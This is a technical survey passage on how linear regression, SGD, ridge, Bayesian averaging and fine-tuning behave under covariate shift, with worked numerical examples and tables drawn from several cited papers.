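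If the true weights are not sparse, the same preference can increase the error. Take the data point (2, 1) with label 5 again, and a target in which only the second input varies, with variance 1. Reducing the effective starting scale from 1 to 0.01 raises the excess risk from 0.006 to 0.97 if the true weights are (2, 1), but lowers it from 0.86 to 0.0002 if they are (2.5, 0). As with the choice of units, one cannot tell from the training data whether the noise will help.

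## Covariate shift and the exactly fitted model

Starting from zero, GD and multi-pass SGD reach the same minimum-norm interpolator whether or not the test covariates shift. The shift changes how much each error in the weights adds to the test loss, and some shifts reduce that amount.

### The ratio of target to source variance

Suppose the source and target covariances have the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues λᵢ on the source and λ̃ᵢ on the target. Fitting the label noise gives the i-th weight a mean squared error of about σ²/(nλᵢ) in the head and nσ²λᵢ/S² in the tail, where S is the sum of the source's tail eigenvalues. The excess risk multiplies this squared error by λᵢ on the source and λ̃ᵢ on the target, so the shift scales each direction's variance by λ̃ᵢ/λᵢ.

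Mallinar and colleagues proved that adding up these terms gives the right variance, up to constant factors, when the tail has a large enough effective rank. If the shift multiplies every head eigenvalue by α and every tail eigenvalue by β, the variance changes from σ²(k/n + n/R_k) to

σ² (α·k/n + β·n/R_k)

where R_k is the effective number of tail directions. Take 1,000 examples, ten head directions and noise with variance 1, and let the shift double the head variances (α = 2) and cut the tail variances to a tenth (β = 0.1).

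| R_k | Variance on the source | Variance on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.010 + 0.050 = 0.060 | 0.020 + 0.005 = 0.025 |
| 90,000 | 0.010 + 0.011 = 0.021 | 0.020 + 0.001 = 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 + 0.001 = 0.011 | 0.020 + 0.0001 = 0.020 |

The same shift more than halves the error in the first row and nearly doubles it in the last. Mallinar and colleagues call a shift beneficial if the excess risk is lower on the target than on the source, and malignant if it is higher. When one of α and β is above 1 and the other below, the change from one to the other comes at

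R_k = |(1 − β)/(α − 1)| · n²/k

They call a model mildly overparameterised if R_k is far below this value and severely overparameterised if it is far above. In the mild case most of the noise error is in the tail, so a shift that shrinks the tail helps even if the head grows. In the severe case most of the noise error is in the head, so a shift that enlarges the head hurts even if the tail shrinks. A shift that shrinks the head and enlarges the tail therefore hurts in the mild case and helps in the severe case. Since the boundary depends on α and β, the same model can be mildly overparameterised for one shift and severely overparameterised for another.

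Bounds with unknown constants can't by themselves settle a comparison as close as 0.011 against 0.020, but the approximation used earlier to calculate double descent has no such constants. For R_k = 20,000, it gives 0.063 on the source and, after multiplying each direction's term by λ̃ᵢ/λᵢ, 0.026 on the target. For R_k = 1,000,000, the corresponding values are 0.011 and 0.020.

Mallinar and colleagues simulated this shift with 60 examples and a growing number of weights, and the source and target errors crossed twice. By the same approximation, the shift begins to help at about 21 weights, still fewer than the number of examples, and stops helping at about 235.

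The total variance of the inputs is a poor guide to whether a shift helps. In another of their simulations, with 500 examples, 70 head directions and 4,830 tail directions, setting α to 1.125 and β to 0.65 slightly raised the total variance, yet the error fell. With α = 0.875 and β = 1.35, the error rose even though the total variance went down.

### What more tail directions protect against

Under the formula, an interpolator's variance on the target still goes to zero as n grows if α grows more slowly than n/k and β more slowly than R_k/n. With 1,000 examples and R_k = 20,000, a shift that makes the tail variances 20 times larger raises the tail's part of the error to 1, as large as the noise variance. With R_k = 1,000,000, the same shift raises the tail's part only to 0.02.

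Adding tail directions gives no such protection in the head, because the term α·k/n does not depend on R_k. If the head variances grow a hundredfold, this term is 1 however long the tail is.

The protection in the tail has two limits. First, the extra directions must not add much total variance, because that would strengthen the built-in ridge penalty S/n. Second, adding directions can raise β. If the source spreads a fixed S over more directions, each has a smaller variance, so a target with variance 1 in all of them has a larger β. The tail then contributes about σ²n/S to the error, regardless of how many directions it has.

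The classification of shifts as beneficial or malignant is based only on variance. Mallinar and colleagues found the bias negligible in their simulations with benign spectra, but their upper and lower bounds on it can be far apart. Bias dominates when the tail carries signal. The model learns almost none of that signal, so a shift that scales the tail by a factor of β multiplies the error from the missed signal by about β.

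### Targets with any covariance

Tang and colleagues removed the assumption that source and target have the same eigenvectors, and allowed the target inputs to be correlated in any way. Their variance bound has the same form as before, with λ̃ᵢ replaced by vᵢᵀΣ_T vᵢ, the target's average squared input along the i-th source eigenvector.

If the source's tail eigenvalues are all equal, the tail part of this bound depends only on the total target variance in the tail. Suppose there are 100 examples and 10,000 tail directions, each with variance 0.01. Label noise then causes an error in each tail weight with a mean square of about 0.0001σ². If the target has the same tail as the source, its total tail variance is 100, so these errors add 0.01σ² to the test error. The increase is the same if all of the target's tail variance is in a single direction. Benign overfitting therefore requires many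 tail directions in the source but not in the target.

The bias is more sensitive to how the target's tail is arranged. For a signal that lies in the head, the bound multiplies the source bias by at most a constant times

(largest ratio of target to source variance in the head) + (largest target variance in the tail)/(S/n)

The second term is small as long as no tail direction of the target has a variance much above the built-in penalty S/n.

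Tang and colleagues tested minimum-norm interpolation with ten head directions and n² tail directions. They drew target covariances at random and scaled them so that the factors in the bound were as large as 100. Larger factors raised the error, but it still fell at a rate close to 1/n in every case. The number of examples the theorem requires grows in proportion to k if source and target have similar heads, and as fast as k³ if the target inputs lie mostly in one head direction.

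### A target that varies equally in every direction

The guarantee fails when the target has large variance throughout the tail. In the earlier example with 100 examples, ten head directions and 10,000 tail directions, the interpolator's excess risk on the source was 0.11. On a target with variance 1 in every direction, it is about 0.93, compared with 0.1 for a model that always predicts zero. Ordinary regression on the ten head inputs alone would have about 0.01. The interpolator fits the noise using directions in which the source inputs hardly vary. This adds little error on the source but much more on the target, where the inputs vary more in those directions.

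A ridge penalty reduces this damage but also shrinks the head weights. Tang and colleagues proved that on some problems no ridge penalty both limits the damage and preserves the head weights well. Their example has a fixed number of head directions with variance 1 and about √n tail directions with variance of about 1/√n. The inputs therefore vary in fewer directions than there are examples, so an exact fit is normally impossible, but the same difficulty arises and is easy to calculate.

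Suppose the true weights lie in the head and the ridge penalty α is well above 1/√n. Ridge shrinks the head weights by a fraction of about α, which adds α²‖w*‖² to the error. It learns a fraction 1/(α√n) of each tail weight. A fully learned tail weight would have a mean squared error of σ²/√n, so the √n tail directions together add about σ²/(nα²) to the target error. Raising α increases the first term and decreases the second. They balance when α is of order n^(−1/4), where both are of order 1/√n. On the source, ridge can reach an error of order 1/n.

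Principal component regression avoids the trade-off. It estimates the top k eigenvectors from the training inputs, runs ordinary regression on those k directions, and sets the weights on all other directions to zero. Tang and colleagues use half the examples for each step. The error on the target is then of order 1/n and comes partly from the regression and partly from inaccuracy in the estimated eigenvectors. In their simulations it fell as n^(−0.99), compared with n^(−0.48) for ridge with the best penalty.

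The lower bound is for ridge, and early-stopped GD achieves an error below it. After training time ηt, GD leaves a fraction e^(−ηt) of the head weights unlearned and learns a fraction of about ηt/√n of each tail weight. Stopping at ηt = ½ log n therefore gives an error of order (log n)²/n. The next table applies the same formulas to 10,000 examples, ten head directions with variance 1, 100 tail directions with variance 0.01, noise of variance 1, and true weights of length 1 in the head.

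| Method | Excess risk, source | Excess risk, target with variance 1 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.011 | 1.0 |
| Ridge, best penalty for the source (0.025) | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| Ridge, best penalty for the target (0.1) | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| GD, best stopping time for the source (ηt ≈ 6) | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Principal component regression | 0.002 | 0.002 |

When tuned on the source, ridge and GD do about equally well there, but GD's error on the target is about a twentieth of ridge's because GD's cut-off is sharper. So implicit regularisation from early stopping can help under covariate shift even without target data for tuning.

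This result depends on a clear gap between head and tail and on a signal that lies in the head. Principal component regression also needs both, and the user must choose k. Unlike the interpolator, it does not need a long tail. If the tail carries signal, principal component regression discards it, and the loss on this target is large.

### Which shifts are harder

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, looked for a way to rank shifts without reference to a particular model. They start from least squares with fewer weights than examples and Gaussian inputs, where the average excess risk on the target is exactly

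σ²/(n − d − 1) · Σᵢ rᵢ/λᵢ, with rᵢ = vᵢᵀΣ_T vᵢ

The rᵢ are the same target variances along source eigenvectors that appear in the bound of Tang and colleagues. By their definition, one target is easier than another if its total variance is no larger and the ratio of its rᵢ to the other's never falls as λᵢ rises. Moving target variance from weak source directions to strong ones therefore makes a target easier.

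Suppose a third of the directions have source variance 2 and the rest have 0.5. A target with variance 1 in every direction is harder than the source and multiplies the error of least squares by 1.5. If the target instead has variance 2.67 in the first group and 0.17 in the second, its total variance is the same, but it is easier than the source and multiplies the error by 0.67.

Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that the ranking also holds for random-feature regression. This model passes the inputs through fixed random weights and a nonlinear function, and trains only the linear layer on top. The proof assumes that the numbers of inputs, features and examples grow in proportion, and that the true weights are random with no preferred direction. When the total input variance stays the same, a harder shift never lowers the bias, and it never lowers the total error if the label noise is below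 a threshold set by the nonlinear function.

By the ranking, doubling the head and shrinking the tail is easier than no shift if the total variance does not rise. This is compatible with the result that such a shift hurts a severely overparameterised model, because the ranking applies to true weights that point in all directions, which put much of the signal in the tail. Suppose the case with R_k = 1,000,000 also has a tail signal of variance 1, which the interpolator hardly learns. The shift then lowers the total excess risk from about 1.02 to 0.14, because the bias falls far more than the variance rises. Tripuraneni and colleagues also found that the variance can rise as shifts become easier, and that with enough label noise the total error rises too.

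Many shifts cannot be ranked this way. In one of their examples, two target distributions have the same four variances but in different source directions, and which target has the higher error depends on the number of random features.

The assumption about the true weights also affects the best ridge penalty. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, the longer version of the work, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) proved that with infinitely many features and equal total variance, the best penalty is the same for every target. Ridge with this penalty returns the average of all weight vectors that could have produced the data, weighted by their probability, which minimises the expected squared error whatever the target covariance. In the table above, where the signal lies only in the head, the best penalty was four times larger on the target than on the source.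 In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) showed that the best penalty under covariate shift can be negative when the training inputs vary equally in all directions.

### Why source and target errors can lie on a line

Researchers have often found that when they plot many image classifiers by their accuracy on ordinary and on shifted test sets, the points fall close to a straight line. On CIFAR-10, for instance, one percentage point of extra accuracy tended to come with 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set. Tripuraneni and colleagues derived an exact line for random-feature regression without a ridge penalty. With N features, n examples and N > n, the error on any target has the form

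a + b · n/(N − n)

where a and b depend on the target but not on N. The source error has the same form with its own a and b. As N changes, the two errors therefore move along a line, whose slope is the ratio of the two values of b. The slope is at least 1 for shifts harder than no shift and at most 1 for easier ones. Accuracies of real classifiers on two versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fit this pattern. The slope was 1.37 for greyscale images and 0.95 for images whose labels people agreed on.

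In the formula, increasing the number of features from N = 2n to N = 11n cuts the last term to a tenth on both source and target. When the shift is hard, this narrows the gap between the two errors. But the gap shrinks only towards the difference between the two values of a, which adding features cannot remove.

The line connects models that differ only in their number of features. Models that differ in other ways, such as the eye-pressure models of D'Amour and colleagues, need not lie on it. The relation is also clearly nonlinear when there are fewer features than examples.

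Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reached a less optimistic result for a similar model. They add a random shift, independent of the input, to every test input, and consider the worst shift within a certain size. Even when overfitting is benign on the source, the excess risk on the target stays above a constant multiple of

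σ²τ (d/N + share of the input variance in small eigenvalues)

where τ measures the size of the shift. Ten times as many features reduce d/N to a tenth but leave the other term unchanged. Averaging the predictions of several models with separately drawn random features has a similar effect to adding features, and helps less when N is already large. Simulations with 40 examples and 40 inputs agreed.

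This does not contradict the shrinking errors found by Tang and colleagues, because Hao and colleagues allow much larger shifts, which can multiply the head variances by an average factor of order n/k. By the formula α·k/n, a factor of that size is enough to keep the error from going to zero. Large changes in the head also occur in practice. Hao and colleagues passed photographs, sketches, clip art and quick drawings through a pretrained image network, and found that several of the largest eigenvalues of its outputs differed markedly between photographs and the other kinds.

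### Tests on images and neural networks

Mallinar and colleagues tested their predictions on CIFAR-10 images of dogs and trucks. They fitted minimum-norm interpolators to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 training images, each with 3,072 pixel values and labelled 0 or 1. The shifted test images came from CIFAR-10C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set. Blur lowered the error because it reduced the variance of the inputs, especially in the fine detail, while Gaussian noise raised the error by adding variance to the tail. The predictions held even though the training and test covariances did not share eigenvectors and no linear model generated the labels.

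Adding noise to a picture of a dog does not change its label, but it changes the prediction by the inner product of the weights w and the noise. If the noise has variance s² in every pixel, it raises the mean squared error by exactly s²‖w‖², ignoring the clipping of pixel values. The minimum-norm interpolator has the smallest ‖w‖ of all exact fits, so noise raises its error the least.

Images with both blur and noise have less variance in the head and more in the tail. Accuracy on them rose at one training-set size and fell at another, and the theory allows both results. The paper's explanation is less secure, because it describes training on 500 images as mild overparameterisation and on 2,000 as severe, while its own definition implies the reverse when the number of pixels is fixed.

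The same study trained neural networks with three hidden layers on 200 synthetic examples until they fitted the noisy labels almost exactly. With 2,000 inputs per example, the networks behaved like the linear interpolator. Their error was lower than on the source under the shift predicted to help and higher under the shift predicted to hurt. With 20 inputs, both shifts raised the error, though the one predicted to help raised it less. Hidden layers of 512 and 2,048 units gave the same pattern, so it depended on the number of inputs relative to the number of examples, not on the number of trained parameters.

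ResNet-18, a standard image network, behaved like the networks with 20 inputs when trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and blur no longer helped. It has about 11.7 million parameters but only 3,072 inputs. The linear theory of beneficial shifts is therefore of little use for understanding networks trained on far more examples than they have inputs, as is usual with images.

### Fine-tuning on labelled target data

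Kim, Kim and Park (2025) later studied how useful a source interpolator is when some labelled target data are available. In *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, they fit the source data exactly and then move to the nearest weights that fit the target data exactly. GD reaches the same weights if it starts from the source solution and trains on the target examples.

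When training on the target data starts from the source solution, the part of that solution it leaves unchanged contains both useful signal and fitted noise. Suppose there are 1,000 weights, 500 source examples and 100 target examples, and all inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Suppose also that the target's true weights have length 1 and differ from the source's true weights by a vector of squared length 0.2. By the formulas of Kim and colleagues, starting from the source solution instead of zero lowers the average bias from 0.90 to 0.54 but adds 0.90σ² to the variance, where σ² is the noise variance. The total error falls from 0.91 to 0.64 when σ² is 0.1, but rises from 1.01 to 1.55 when σ² is 1.

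Covariate shift can improve this trade-off. Kim and colleagues identify "free-lunch" shifts, which reduce the variance from the source solution while preserving the gain in bias. The eigenvalue ratio may explain why such shifts exist. In directions where the source inputs vary more than the target inputs, noise fitted on the source adds little error on the target.

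## Directions in which the training data do not vary

Some features have the same value in every training example. Every patient in a drug trial may get the same dose, and the corner pixels of scanned digits may always be black. If a feature is zero in every training example, GD and SGD leave its weight at its starting value, because they never change the weights in directions orthogonal to all the training inputs. If two sensors always agree in training, (1, −1) is also such a direction, even though both readings vary.

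Suppose the target inputs do vary in such a direction, with variance λ̃, and are uncorrelated there with the other directions. If the starting weight is w₀ and the true weight is w*, the direction adds

λ̃ (w₀ − w*)²

to the excess risk on the target. Label noise and stopping time make no difference, because training never changes this weight. If the source distribution has no variance in this direction, even unlimited source data would leave the error unchanged.

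### What a zero start assumes

With a target variance of 1, the excess risk from this direction is as follows.

| Starting weight | True weight is 0 | True weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a drug trial where every patient receives the same dose, centring the inputs makes the dose zero for every patient. A linear model whose weights start at zero then predicts that changing the dose has no effect. The trial data cannot show whether this prediction is right, because they fit a useless drug and a useful one equally well.

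Zero is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known. If the true weight is equally likely to be positive or negative and has variance τ², starting from zero gives an average error of τ²λ̃, while a random start with variance s² gives (τ² + s²)λ̃. Zero also minimises the worst-case error when only a bound on the true weight's size is known. But τ² may be large, and it cannot be estimated from the training data.

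In directions in which the training data do not vary, the implicit regularisation of gradient descent is an assumption about the target that the training data cannot test. Finding the right weights in these directions requires target labels or knowledge from another source.

### Inputs stuck at a non-zero value

An input that always equals 1 in training acts as a second intercept, as *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) points out for linear networks. The training data determine only the sum of the intercept and the input's weight. Suppose that sum is 2. Gradient descent starting from zero changes both by the same amount at each step, so each ends at 1. If the input changes to −1 in the target data, the model predicts 0. Centring the input before training makes it zero throughout the training data, so its weight stays at zero, the intercept becomes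 2, and the model predicts 2 in the target data.

If the true intercept and weight are both 1, the correct target prediction is 0, which the model without centring gives. If they are 2 and 0, the correct prediction is 2, which the centred model gives. The other model has a squared error of 4 in each case. Centring is a routine preprocessing step, but here it determines which assumption about the target is built into the model.

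Adding layers or starting from smaller weights can have a similar effect to centring. In experiments with linear networks, *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) found that either change brought the error closer to that of a model that ignores the frozen input. In diagonal networks, this happens because the weight of the frozen input is a product of several small parameters and grows slowly at first, while the intercept is a single parameter and fits the constant quickly. *Generalization on the Unseen* proved that diagonal networks and two-layer fully connected ones put the constant into the intercept, apart from some "leakage" onto the frozen input.

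### Dead pixels

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, used directions in which the training data do not vary to explain why Bayesian neural networks can do badly on shifted test data. A Bayesian network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its weights, and updates it on the training data to get the posterior. It then averages the predictions of many weight vectors drawn from the posterior. On CIFAR-10 images, one such network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a network trained in the usual way, but on heavily pixelated versions of the test images its accuracy was only 44%, against 69% for the usual network.

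For example, "dead pixels" are black in every training image, so the data don't constrain their weights. The posterior for these weights is therefore the same as the prior, and each draw from the posterior gives them random values. Ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, instead finds the single most probable weight vector. This sets the dead-pixel weights to zero, so noise in those pixels has no effect on predictions.

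To test this, Izmailov and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They drew the Bayesian weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, and used 90 draws per network. These are some of the accuracies for a fully connected network on MNIST.

| Test images | SGD with weight decay | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
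| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% |
| Added stripes | 34.1% | 34.8% |

A more direct test added noise only along chosen directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least damaged the Bayesian average but hardly affected the SGD solution. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variance.

The failure requires a nonlinear model. In Bayesian linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the average prediction equals the prediction of the most probable weights. Suppose there are 100 dead pixels, with the prior variance of 0.01 and noise standard deviation of 3 used in the MNIST experiment. Noise on the dead pixels then changes a linear model's output by a random amount, which has a standard deviation of about 3 across draws of the weights and averages to zero. The changes no longer average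 to zero after a hidden unit that replaces negative values with zero (a ReLU). If the unit's input was 0 on the clean image, its output is now about 1.2 on average.

The paper's proposed remedy is a prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs vary little. For a convolutional network on noisy MNIST images, this prior raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. It works because it builds in the assumption that those directions are irrelevant, which is true of noise added to a picture of a digit.

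Even without a shift, unseen directions can cause errors when there are too few training examples to cover the source distribution. With 50 MNIST training images, the Bayesian average reached 53.4% accuracy on ordinary test images, while SGD reached 66.4%. With 1,000 images, both reached about 90%.

### Starting scale and weight decay

SGD alone does not move the dead-pixel weights to zero, but weight decay shrinks them towards it by multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ here is the penalty strength. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, 37% of the starting weight remains after 10,000 steps and about 0.005% after 100,000.

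Without weight decay, the outcome depends on the scale of the starting weights. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on MNIST without weight decay, drawing the starting weights uniformly from a range that they varied from ±0.001 to ±1. Smaller starting weights gave better accuracy on most kinds of corrupted image. At the usual starting scale, removing weight decay did little harm because the weights were already small.

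Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a related result for classifiers whose training inputs all lie in a subspace. When only the first layer is trained, the output's sensitivity to changes orthogonal to the data is proportional, up to constant factors, to the scale of the initial weights. T steps of weight decay multiply their upper bound on this sensitivity by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ.

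Suppose a linear model has 10,000 input features, each of size about 1, the training data vary in only half the directions, and the starting weights have variance 1/10,000. Training does not change the part of the weight vector that lies in the other half of the directions, which has a length of about 0.71. Moving an input vector by 1.4 along this part changes the prediction by 1, although the input vector has a length of about 100. An attacker who knows the weights could exploit this, but random noise of the same total size would have far less effect.

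Weight decay is an explicit penalty, so its benefit here is not implicit regularisation. It can also do harm, because a pretrained model may already have accurate weights in directions where its new training data do not vary, and weight decay gradually shrinks those weights towards zero.

### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

In linear regression, gradient descent without weight decay leaves the pretrained weights unchanged in every direction orthogonal to the training inputs. A model with two trained layers can lose accuracy on inputs with components in those directions, even though the gradient for its first layer is still zero there.

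Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a model that predicts vᵀBx, where the pretrained matrix B maps the input to a few features and v is a new output layer. Fine-tuning trains both B and v on source data, while linear probing trains only v. Each row of the gradient for B is a linear combination of training inputs, so fine-tuning does not change the features of an input orthogonal to all of them. But it fits v to the changed features of the source data, and the model applies the same v to the unchanged features.

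Suppose there is one feature, B = (1, 1), and the true weights are also (1, 1). The only training example is x = (1, 0) with label 1, and v starts at 0. Linear probing raises v to 1, which gives the correct weights. Fine-tuning changes B to (b, 1) and stops when vb = 1. With very small steps, b² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, so training stops at b ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The final weights are (1, 0.79). They fit the training example exactly, but the excess risk is 0.046 on a target distribution where the second input has variance 1.

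Early stopping does not help, because v is even smaller earlier in training. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the pretrained features are perfect and the output layer is randomly initialised, under mild conditions fine-tuning has a target error above zero throughout training, while linear probing reduces it to zero. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better than linear probing on the source data, because it can correct the features.

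The target result depends on good features. If the true weights in the example are (1, 0), the pretrained feature weights the second input incorrectly, and the excess risk is 1 for linear probing and 0.62 for fine-tuning.

### Training the output layer first

The distortion happens because v starts far from its best value. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose linear probing first, then fine-tuning all layers (LP-FT). In the example, linear probing sets v to 1, so the training error is already zero when fine-tuning starts and the weights do not change. They also prove that LP-FT has no target error when the features are perfect, although linear probing alone does equally well in that case.

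The comparison used six source datasets and ten shifted test sets for image classification. In one case, the networks trained on sketches and then classified photographs, clip art and paintings.

| Method | Average accuracy, source | Average accuracy, target |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators had tried to reproduce the original data. Fine-tuning also did better, by 71% to 66%, on a shifted set of animal pictures when the pretrained features were worse. Even when the researchers used the target test data to choose the stopping time and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

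The evidence for the mechanism itself is weaker. On the animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. The target features moved less, as predicted, but in the linear model the features of inputs orthogonal to the training data would not have moved at all. LP-FT moved both by about a twentieth as much, which fits the theory better.

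### What later work found

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) gives a second reason why LP-FT preserves features. In classification, linear probing greatly increases the norm of the output layer, from about 1 to 25 on one text dataset. A small change in the features then has a large effect on the output, so fine-tuning needs to change them less. The larger norm can also make the model overconfident, but rescaling the outputs after training largely corrects this.

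LP-FT can fail when the new task needs a feature that pretraining did not supply. Linear probing then can't fit the data, and the output layer partly compensates for the missing feature. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studied this case with 20 pretrained features, one new feature and 4,000 examples. LP-FT delayed the distortion, but the final distortion was about as large as with ordinary fine-tuning. Training the output layer much faster than the first layer almost eliminated it. In the two-weight example, making the output layer's step size 100 times larger gives final weights of (1, 0.995) instead of (1, 0.79).

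An explicit penalty on the distance between the first layer and its pretrained weights also worked well in their experiment. They note that it could hinder tasks that require changing those weights. Their test data came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, so the experiment measured damage to the features but not accuracy under shift.

The scale of the weights before pretraining also matters. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita et al., 2026) derives exact errors for diagonal linear networks and finds four regimes, each suited to different tasks. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers let a network reuse and refine its features, which helps when the new task needs only some of them.

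Results on accuracy are mixed. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) found that linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) consistently did better than standard methods for adapting a shared model to each user's data. But *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reported that LP-FT often lowered performance when fine-tuning data were scarce. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven methods on shifted images and found that accuracy ranged from 61% for linear probing to 73% for full fine-tuning.

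The linear theory allows for such reversals, since it predicts that frozen features do better only when they are accurate in directions in which the fine-tuning data do not vary, and this accuracy cannot be measured from those data.

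## One-pass SGD under covariate shift, compared with the best possible method

In a direction where the source inputs do not vary, training leaves the weight at its starting value. More often the inputs vary a little, and one pass of SGD learns part of the true weight along with some label noise. Both the missing part and the noise can cause much more error on the target data than on the source data. Wu and colleagues worked out the size of this effect in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, first for SGD on source data alone and then for SGD that continues on target data.

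### Training on source data only

Suppose SGD starts from zero with step size η and repeatedly halves it, so that N = n/log n. Label noise then gives the weight in direction i a mean squared error of about σ²/(Nλᵢ) if the source eigenvalue λᵢ is above the cut-off 1/(ηN), and about σ²η²Nλᵢ if it is below. Let λ̃ᵢ be the target's average squared input along the same direction. Multiplying each error by λ̃ᵢ and adding up gives a variance on the target of about σ²D_T/N, where

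D_T = Σᵢ≤ₖ* λ̃ᵢ/λᵢ + (ηN)² Σᵢ>ₖ* λᵢλ̃ᵢ

and k* is the number of source eigenvalues above the cut-off. Without a shift, every ratio in the first sum is 1 and D_T is the effective dimension of SGD on the source. The formula does not require the source and target to have the same eigenvectors.

In this example, the source eigenvalues are again i⁻², with η = 0.1 and N = 100,000, so ηN = 10,000 and k* = 100. The eigenvalues sum to about 1.645. The target has the same total variance, spread evenly over the first 1,000 directions, so each of those directions has λ̃ᵢ = 0.001645.

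- In the first 100 directions, the ratio λ̃ᵢ/λᵢ is 0.001645i². The squares of the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 338,350, so this part is about 557.
- From direction 101 to direction 1,000, the source eigenvalues add up to 0.00895. Multiplying by 0.001645 and by 10,000² gives about 1,472.

D_T is therefore about 2,030, compared with 133 on the source, and the variance rises from 0.0013σ² to 0.020σ². Summing the squared shares directly gives 1,450 instead of 2,030, so the simplified formula is again close. Direction 1 contributes almost nothing and direction 100 contributes 16. More than two-thirds of the total comes from directions that SGD has only partly learned.

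The noise in SGD's weight along any direction, above or below the cut-off, has a mean square of at most about ησ². The variance on the target is therefore at most about ησ² times the total variance of the target inputs. This bound is 0.16σ² here, however the input variance is divided among directions. The minimum-norm interpolator has no such bound, as the peak at d = n shows.

A smaller step size lowers the limit but leaves more of the signal unlearned. If source and target have the same eigenvectors, the bias on the target is about

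Σᵢ λ̃ᵢ e^(−2ηNλᵢ) (w*ᵢ)²

The next table uses the same source and target, with the true weights set to 1 in each of the first 1,000 directions. Always predicting zero then gives an excess risk of about 1.64 on both source and target.

| | ηN = 10,000 | ηN = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension, source | 133 | 42 |
| Effective dimension, target | 2,030 | 68 |
| Bias, source | 0.005 | 0.019 |
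| Bias, target | 1.27 | 1.52 |

Reducing the step size tenfold divides the effective dimension by three on the source and by thirty on the target. But variance contributes little to the error here unless the labels are very noisy. SGD has learned nearly all the signal that matters on the source, but less than a quarter of what matters on the target.

The full upper bound adds a multiple of the unlearned source signal to σ², as it does without a shift. Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form, which matches the upper bound up to constant factors when the signal variance on the source is at most a fixed multiple of σ². The constants in the two bounds on the variance differ by a factor of at least 3,200, so the bounds are more useful for working out how the error scales than for predicting its size.

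The target can also be one group within the training population. *Group Excess Risk Bound of Overparameterized Linear Regression with Constant-Stepsize SGD*, by Subramonian, Sagun and colleagues, proves a bound for any group, inside or outside that population, in terms of the covariance spectra of both, and checks it on simulated data. A simpler limit also holds for groups inside the population if the same true weights apply to everyone. The overall excess risk is then the average over groups, weighted by their size, so a group that makes up a fraction p of the population has at most 1/p times the overall excess risk. For a group that makes up 1%, this allows an excess risk up to 100 times the overall figure. No such limit holds for a group outside the population.

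### How many source examples replace a target example

With unlimited source data, SGD would learn the true weights as long as the source varies in every direction. Wu and colleagues asked how many source examples are enough to match SGD trained on a given number of target examples, when both runs use their best step sizes. They assumed the source and target covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors.

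The argument has two steps. Let D be the effective dimension of the model trained on target data, and write N_S and η_S for the source run and N_T and η_T for the target run. The noise error of the target run is σ²D/N_T. By the limit above, the source run has no more noise than this, up to a constant, if

η_S = D / (N_T tr Σ_T)

The source run must also learn each direction at least as well as the target run does. It does so if η_S N_S λᵢ is at least four times η_T N_T λ̃ᵢ in every direction that the target run learns. Let ρ be the largest ratio λ̃ᵢ/λᵢ among those directions. Since η_T tr Σ_T is at most a constant, both conditions hold once

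N_S ≥ constant × N_T² ρ/D

About n² source examples can be as useful as n target examples. The number is squared because SGD on source data takes small steps to limit noise in directions where the target data vary more, and smaller steps require more examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100,000 source examples are as useful as 1,000 target examples if ρ = 1 and D = 10.

This is an upper limit on the number of source examples needed, and it can be far too high. When there is no shift, ρ is 1 and n source examples are worth n target examples, but the condition still requires n²/D source examples.

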